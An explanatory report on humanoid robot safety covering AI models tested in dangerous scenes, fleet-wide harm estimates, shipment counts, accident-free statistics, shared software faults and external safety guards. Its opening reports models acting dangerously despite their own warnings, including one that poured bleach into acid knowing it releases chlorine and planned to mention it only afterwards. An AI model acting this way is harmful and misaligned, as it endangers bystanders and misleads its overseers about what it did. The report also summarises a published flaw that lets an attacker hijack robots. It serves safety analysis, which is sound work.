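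*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six AI models on harmless-sounding instructions in dangerous scenes. In one task, a person asks the robot to clear a knife off a chopping board when the only free space is a child's toy box. Across eleven tasks, the models chose the dangerous action 14% of the time when they only described in a chat what a robot should do, and 47% of the time when they controlled a simulated arm.

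Only the three open-weight models, which anyone can download, became more dangerous. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. Two OpenAI models never exceeded 10%, though they left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished when controlling the arm. In 73% of unsafe attempts, the model's output contained a warning about the danger before it acted. In one case, DeepSeek's model wrote that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, then poured it and planned to mention the gas afterwards.

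GPT-6 Astra looks safe in Alt's tests but unsafe in those of Leet and colleagues. Alt counted dangerous outcomes in a simulator, while Leet and colleagues counted refusals on real robot arms, and a robot that doesn't refuse a task may still fail to do it. The instructions also differed. Running the same tasks in both settings would show how much the real arms mattered. Until somebody does this, a good safety score in a chat is weak evidence about a robot's safety. A good score on everyday tasks is also weak evidence. *From bits to atoms* (2026) reports that, on one laboratory benchmark, the safety performance of general-purpose models fell by 32.0% on average in high-risk scenes.

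### One operator, many robots

Teleoperation limits how many robots can be active. A company with 100 operators on duty, each controlling one robot, can run 100 robots at a time, however many it owns. A robot that works 20 hours a day all year is active for 7,300 hours, while a full-time operator works about 2,000. A million such robots would therefore need about 3.7 million operators, so they would be an expensive way to replace workers.

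This limit loosens as robots become more autonomous, and disappears only when they no longer need human help. If a robot needs help 5% of the time, one operator could in principle look after 20. But if the robots need help independently of one another, two or more of the 20 will need it at the same moment about 26% of the time. With ten robots, that falls to about 9%. A delay does little harm if the waiting robot is holding a towel, but could be dangerous if it is holding a pan of hot oil. Companies save money by giving each operator more robots, but Gao and colleagues warn that withholding help a robot needs can undermine safety.

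Once robots need almost no help, the number in use depends on how many factories can build and customers will buy.

### Total harm

The harm a fleet does in a year is

total harm = robots × hours per robot × harmful events per hour × average severity

By May 2026, China had given identity numbers to 28,000 humanoids from more than 100 manufacturers, according to The Independent's *China set to give all humanoid robots digital identity numbers* (2026). If each worked 2,000 hours a year, about as much as a full-time employee, and caused one harmful event per million hours, together they would cause 56 harmful events a year. That rate is invented, but it would be very good for a machine working among people.

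28,000 × 2,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 56 events a year

A million robots with the same hours and the same rate would cause 2,000. To keep the number at 56, each would have to be about 36 times safer per hour.

The estimate of 2,000 hours a year per robot is probably too high for now. Most Chinese humanoids are still "performative rather than functional", according to *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports a national goal of more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of 2026. If 10,000 worked 2,000 hours a year and the other 18,000 worked only 200, the fleet would cause about 24 events a year.

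A few severe accidents can do more total harm than many milder ones. On the invented scale used earlier, a kick that costs a child some teeth counts as 10 units and a death as 1,000, so 56 kicks add up to 560 units. A thousand heavy robots that each killed someone once per million hours would cause two deaths a year, or 2,000 units.

### How many robots there are

Nobody knows precisely how many humanoids there are. The table compares counts from WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and two articles in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) and *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026).

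| Who counted | Shipped in the first half of 2026 | Forecast of yearly shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | 500,000 by 2030 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Over 50,000 in 2026 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 750,000 in 2030 |
| Frost & Sullivan | 36,000 | Not given |
| A Chinese industry body | Over 40,000, from China alone | Not given |

The highest count is more than twice the lowest, perhaps because the firms define humanoids or shipments differently. Any injury rate based on these counts would be uncertain by at least the same factor. The most recent figures come from Counterpoint, which counted over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

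If shipments grow at a steady pace from about 60,000 in 2026 to either of the 2030 forecasts, the millionth humanoid will ship during 2030. The firms making these forecasts sell research to the industry, so they benefit when it grows quickly.

The harm robots do depends on where they are used as well as how many there are. According to Counterpoint, over 60% of shipments in the first half of the year went to shows, research and data collection. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places, while factory and warehouse use was still mostly at the trial stage, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). The manufacturer AGIBOT expects to have about 1,000 robots in one Chinese theme park chain by the end of the year. A robot in a theme park has more people within reach than one in a laboratory, so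 its rate of harmful events per hour may well be higher.

### What an accident-free record can prove

The true rate of harm for humanoids could be far from one event per million hours. If harmful events occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of getting through T hours without one is

e^(−rT)

If events occur at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours falls to 5% when rT is about 3. After T hours without an event, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/T.

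This rule gave the earlier bound on Digit's falls, since 3/65,000 is about one in 22,000. Infocity gives no injury count for those 65,000 hours, but if no Digit seriously injured anyone, the same bound applies to serious injuries. At that upper limit, 28,000 robots working 2,000 hours a year each would cause nearly 2,600 serious injuries a year, though the record is also consistent with none.

The bound is even weaker for robots working beside people, because much of Digit's work took place behind barriers. If people were within the robots' reach for a tenth of the hours, the record would rule out only rates above about one injury per 2,200 hours spent near people.

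To support a claim that events happen less than once per million hours, a fleet needs to operate for a combined total of about 3 million hours without one. A fleet of 1,500 robots working full time could do that in a year. If one event occurred, the fleet would need a total of about 4.7 million hours to support the same claim.

A software update can change the rate, so in principle the count of hours starts again with each new version. A company that updated its robots every month would need 18,000 robots working full time to collect 3 million hours on each version. Engineers can reuse some of the old evidence if they know exactly what changed, but that is harder with a neural network, because retraining it for one task may change how the robot does another.

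A large fleet could provide the evidence quickly if somebody recorded it. China's 28,000 humanoids, each working 2,000 hours a year, would together reach 3 million hours in about 20 days. China's identity system tracks each robot from manufacture to disposal, according to AzerNEWS's *China launches national ID system for humanoid robots*. If it also recorded working hours and injuries, regulators could calculate the injury rate directly. The United States and Europe have no equivalent system, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*.

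### Faults that robots share

The formula for total harm gives an average, and two fleets with the same average can fail very differently. If each of 1,000 robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous fault every year, the fleet averages one failure a year. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more robots fail in the same year is about one in 9 million. If the robots instead share one program, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an update that makes them all fail, the average is still one failure a year, but all 1,000 robots fail together.

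Failures are harder to deal with when they happen to many robots at once. When motor bearings wear out, other owners can learn of the problem from the first accident before their own robots fail. A bad software update may reach all the robots overnight, and they may all need help from the same few operators. The manufacturer can send a repair to every robot just as fast over the same connection, which it can't do for a bad bearing.

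Five manufacturers accounted for 85% of shipments in the third quarter of 2026. Google DeepMind's models can control robots from several makers, so a shared fault could also affect more than one brand.

An attacker can exploit software that many robots share. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1. An attacker within wireless range could use it to take full control of a robot, which could then spread the attack to others nearby. The researchers did not report that anyone had been hurt, and Unitree later said it had fixed most of the problems. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) states that compromising a single point in a network can be enough to cause physical harm.

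### Limits outside the AI controller

Engineers can place a separate check, which Leet and colleagues call a guard, between the AI controller and the motors. A guard can trim a command to fit the robot's limits, restrict how far the robot moves in one action, or reject the command and stop the trial. Digit 5's separate safety controller works on a similar principle.

*Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) describes a check for a humanoid's whole body that runs more than 1,000 times a second and can enforce joint limits, distance from obstacles and balance. Engineers can add these constraints after training the robot. The team tested the check in simulation and on a real humanoid.

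Liu and colleagues explain that many such systems look for the smallest change to a command that will keep the robot within a safe set of states. In their switching experiment, the tool slowed down near the wrong switch. Similarly, a system might let a robot's hand approach a person at 1 m/s from 50 cm away but only at 0.2 m/s from 10 cm.

These limits work regardless of what caused the bad command. A speed cap protects bystanders from a programming error, a misread scene or a careless operator. It also protects them from a hijacked robot, provided the attacker cannot change the cap. A robot that could not move its feet faster than 1 m/s would have hit the boy in Xinjiang much less hard, but that limit would also have made a martial arts show nearly impossible.

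A robot can enforce a speed or torque limit using only its own joint sensors. A limit on distance from people is harder to enforce because it depends on detecting them, and it fails if the cameras miss someone. No limit on commands can guarantee that a robot stays upright after a motor fails.

Speed and force limits also don't prevent harm from gentle actions. A robot can pour bleach into acid, put a knife in a toy box or give a patient the wrong pills without moving fast or pressing hard. Alt suggests a monitor that checks each pour or placement against the laboratory's records. That could work in a laboratory that tracks every bottle, but few kitchens keep such records.

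A guard can be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly, which is not yet possible with a large neural network. But manufacturers will usually install the same guard in every robot of a given model, so a wrong setting could leave all of them unprotected at once.
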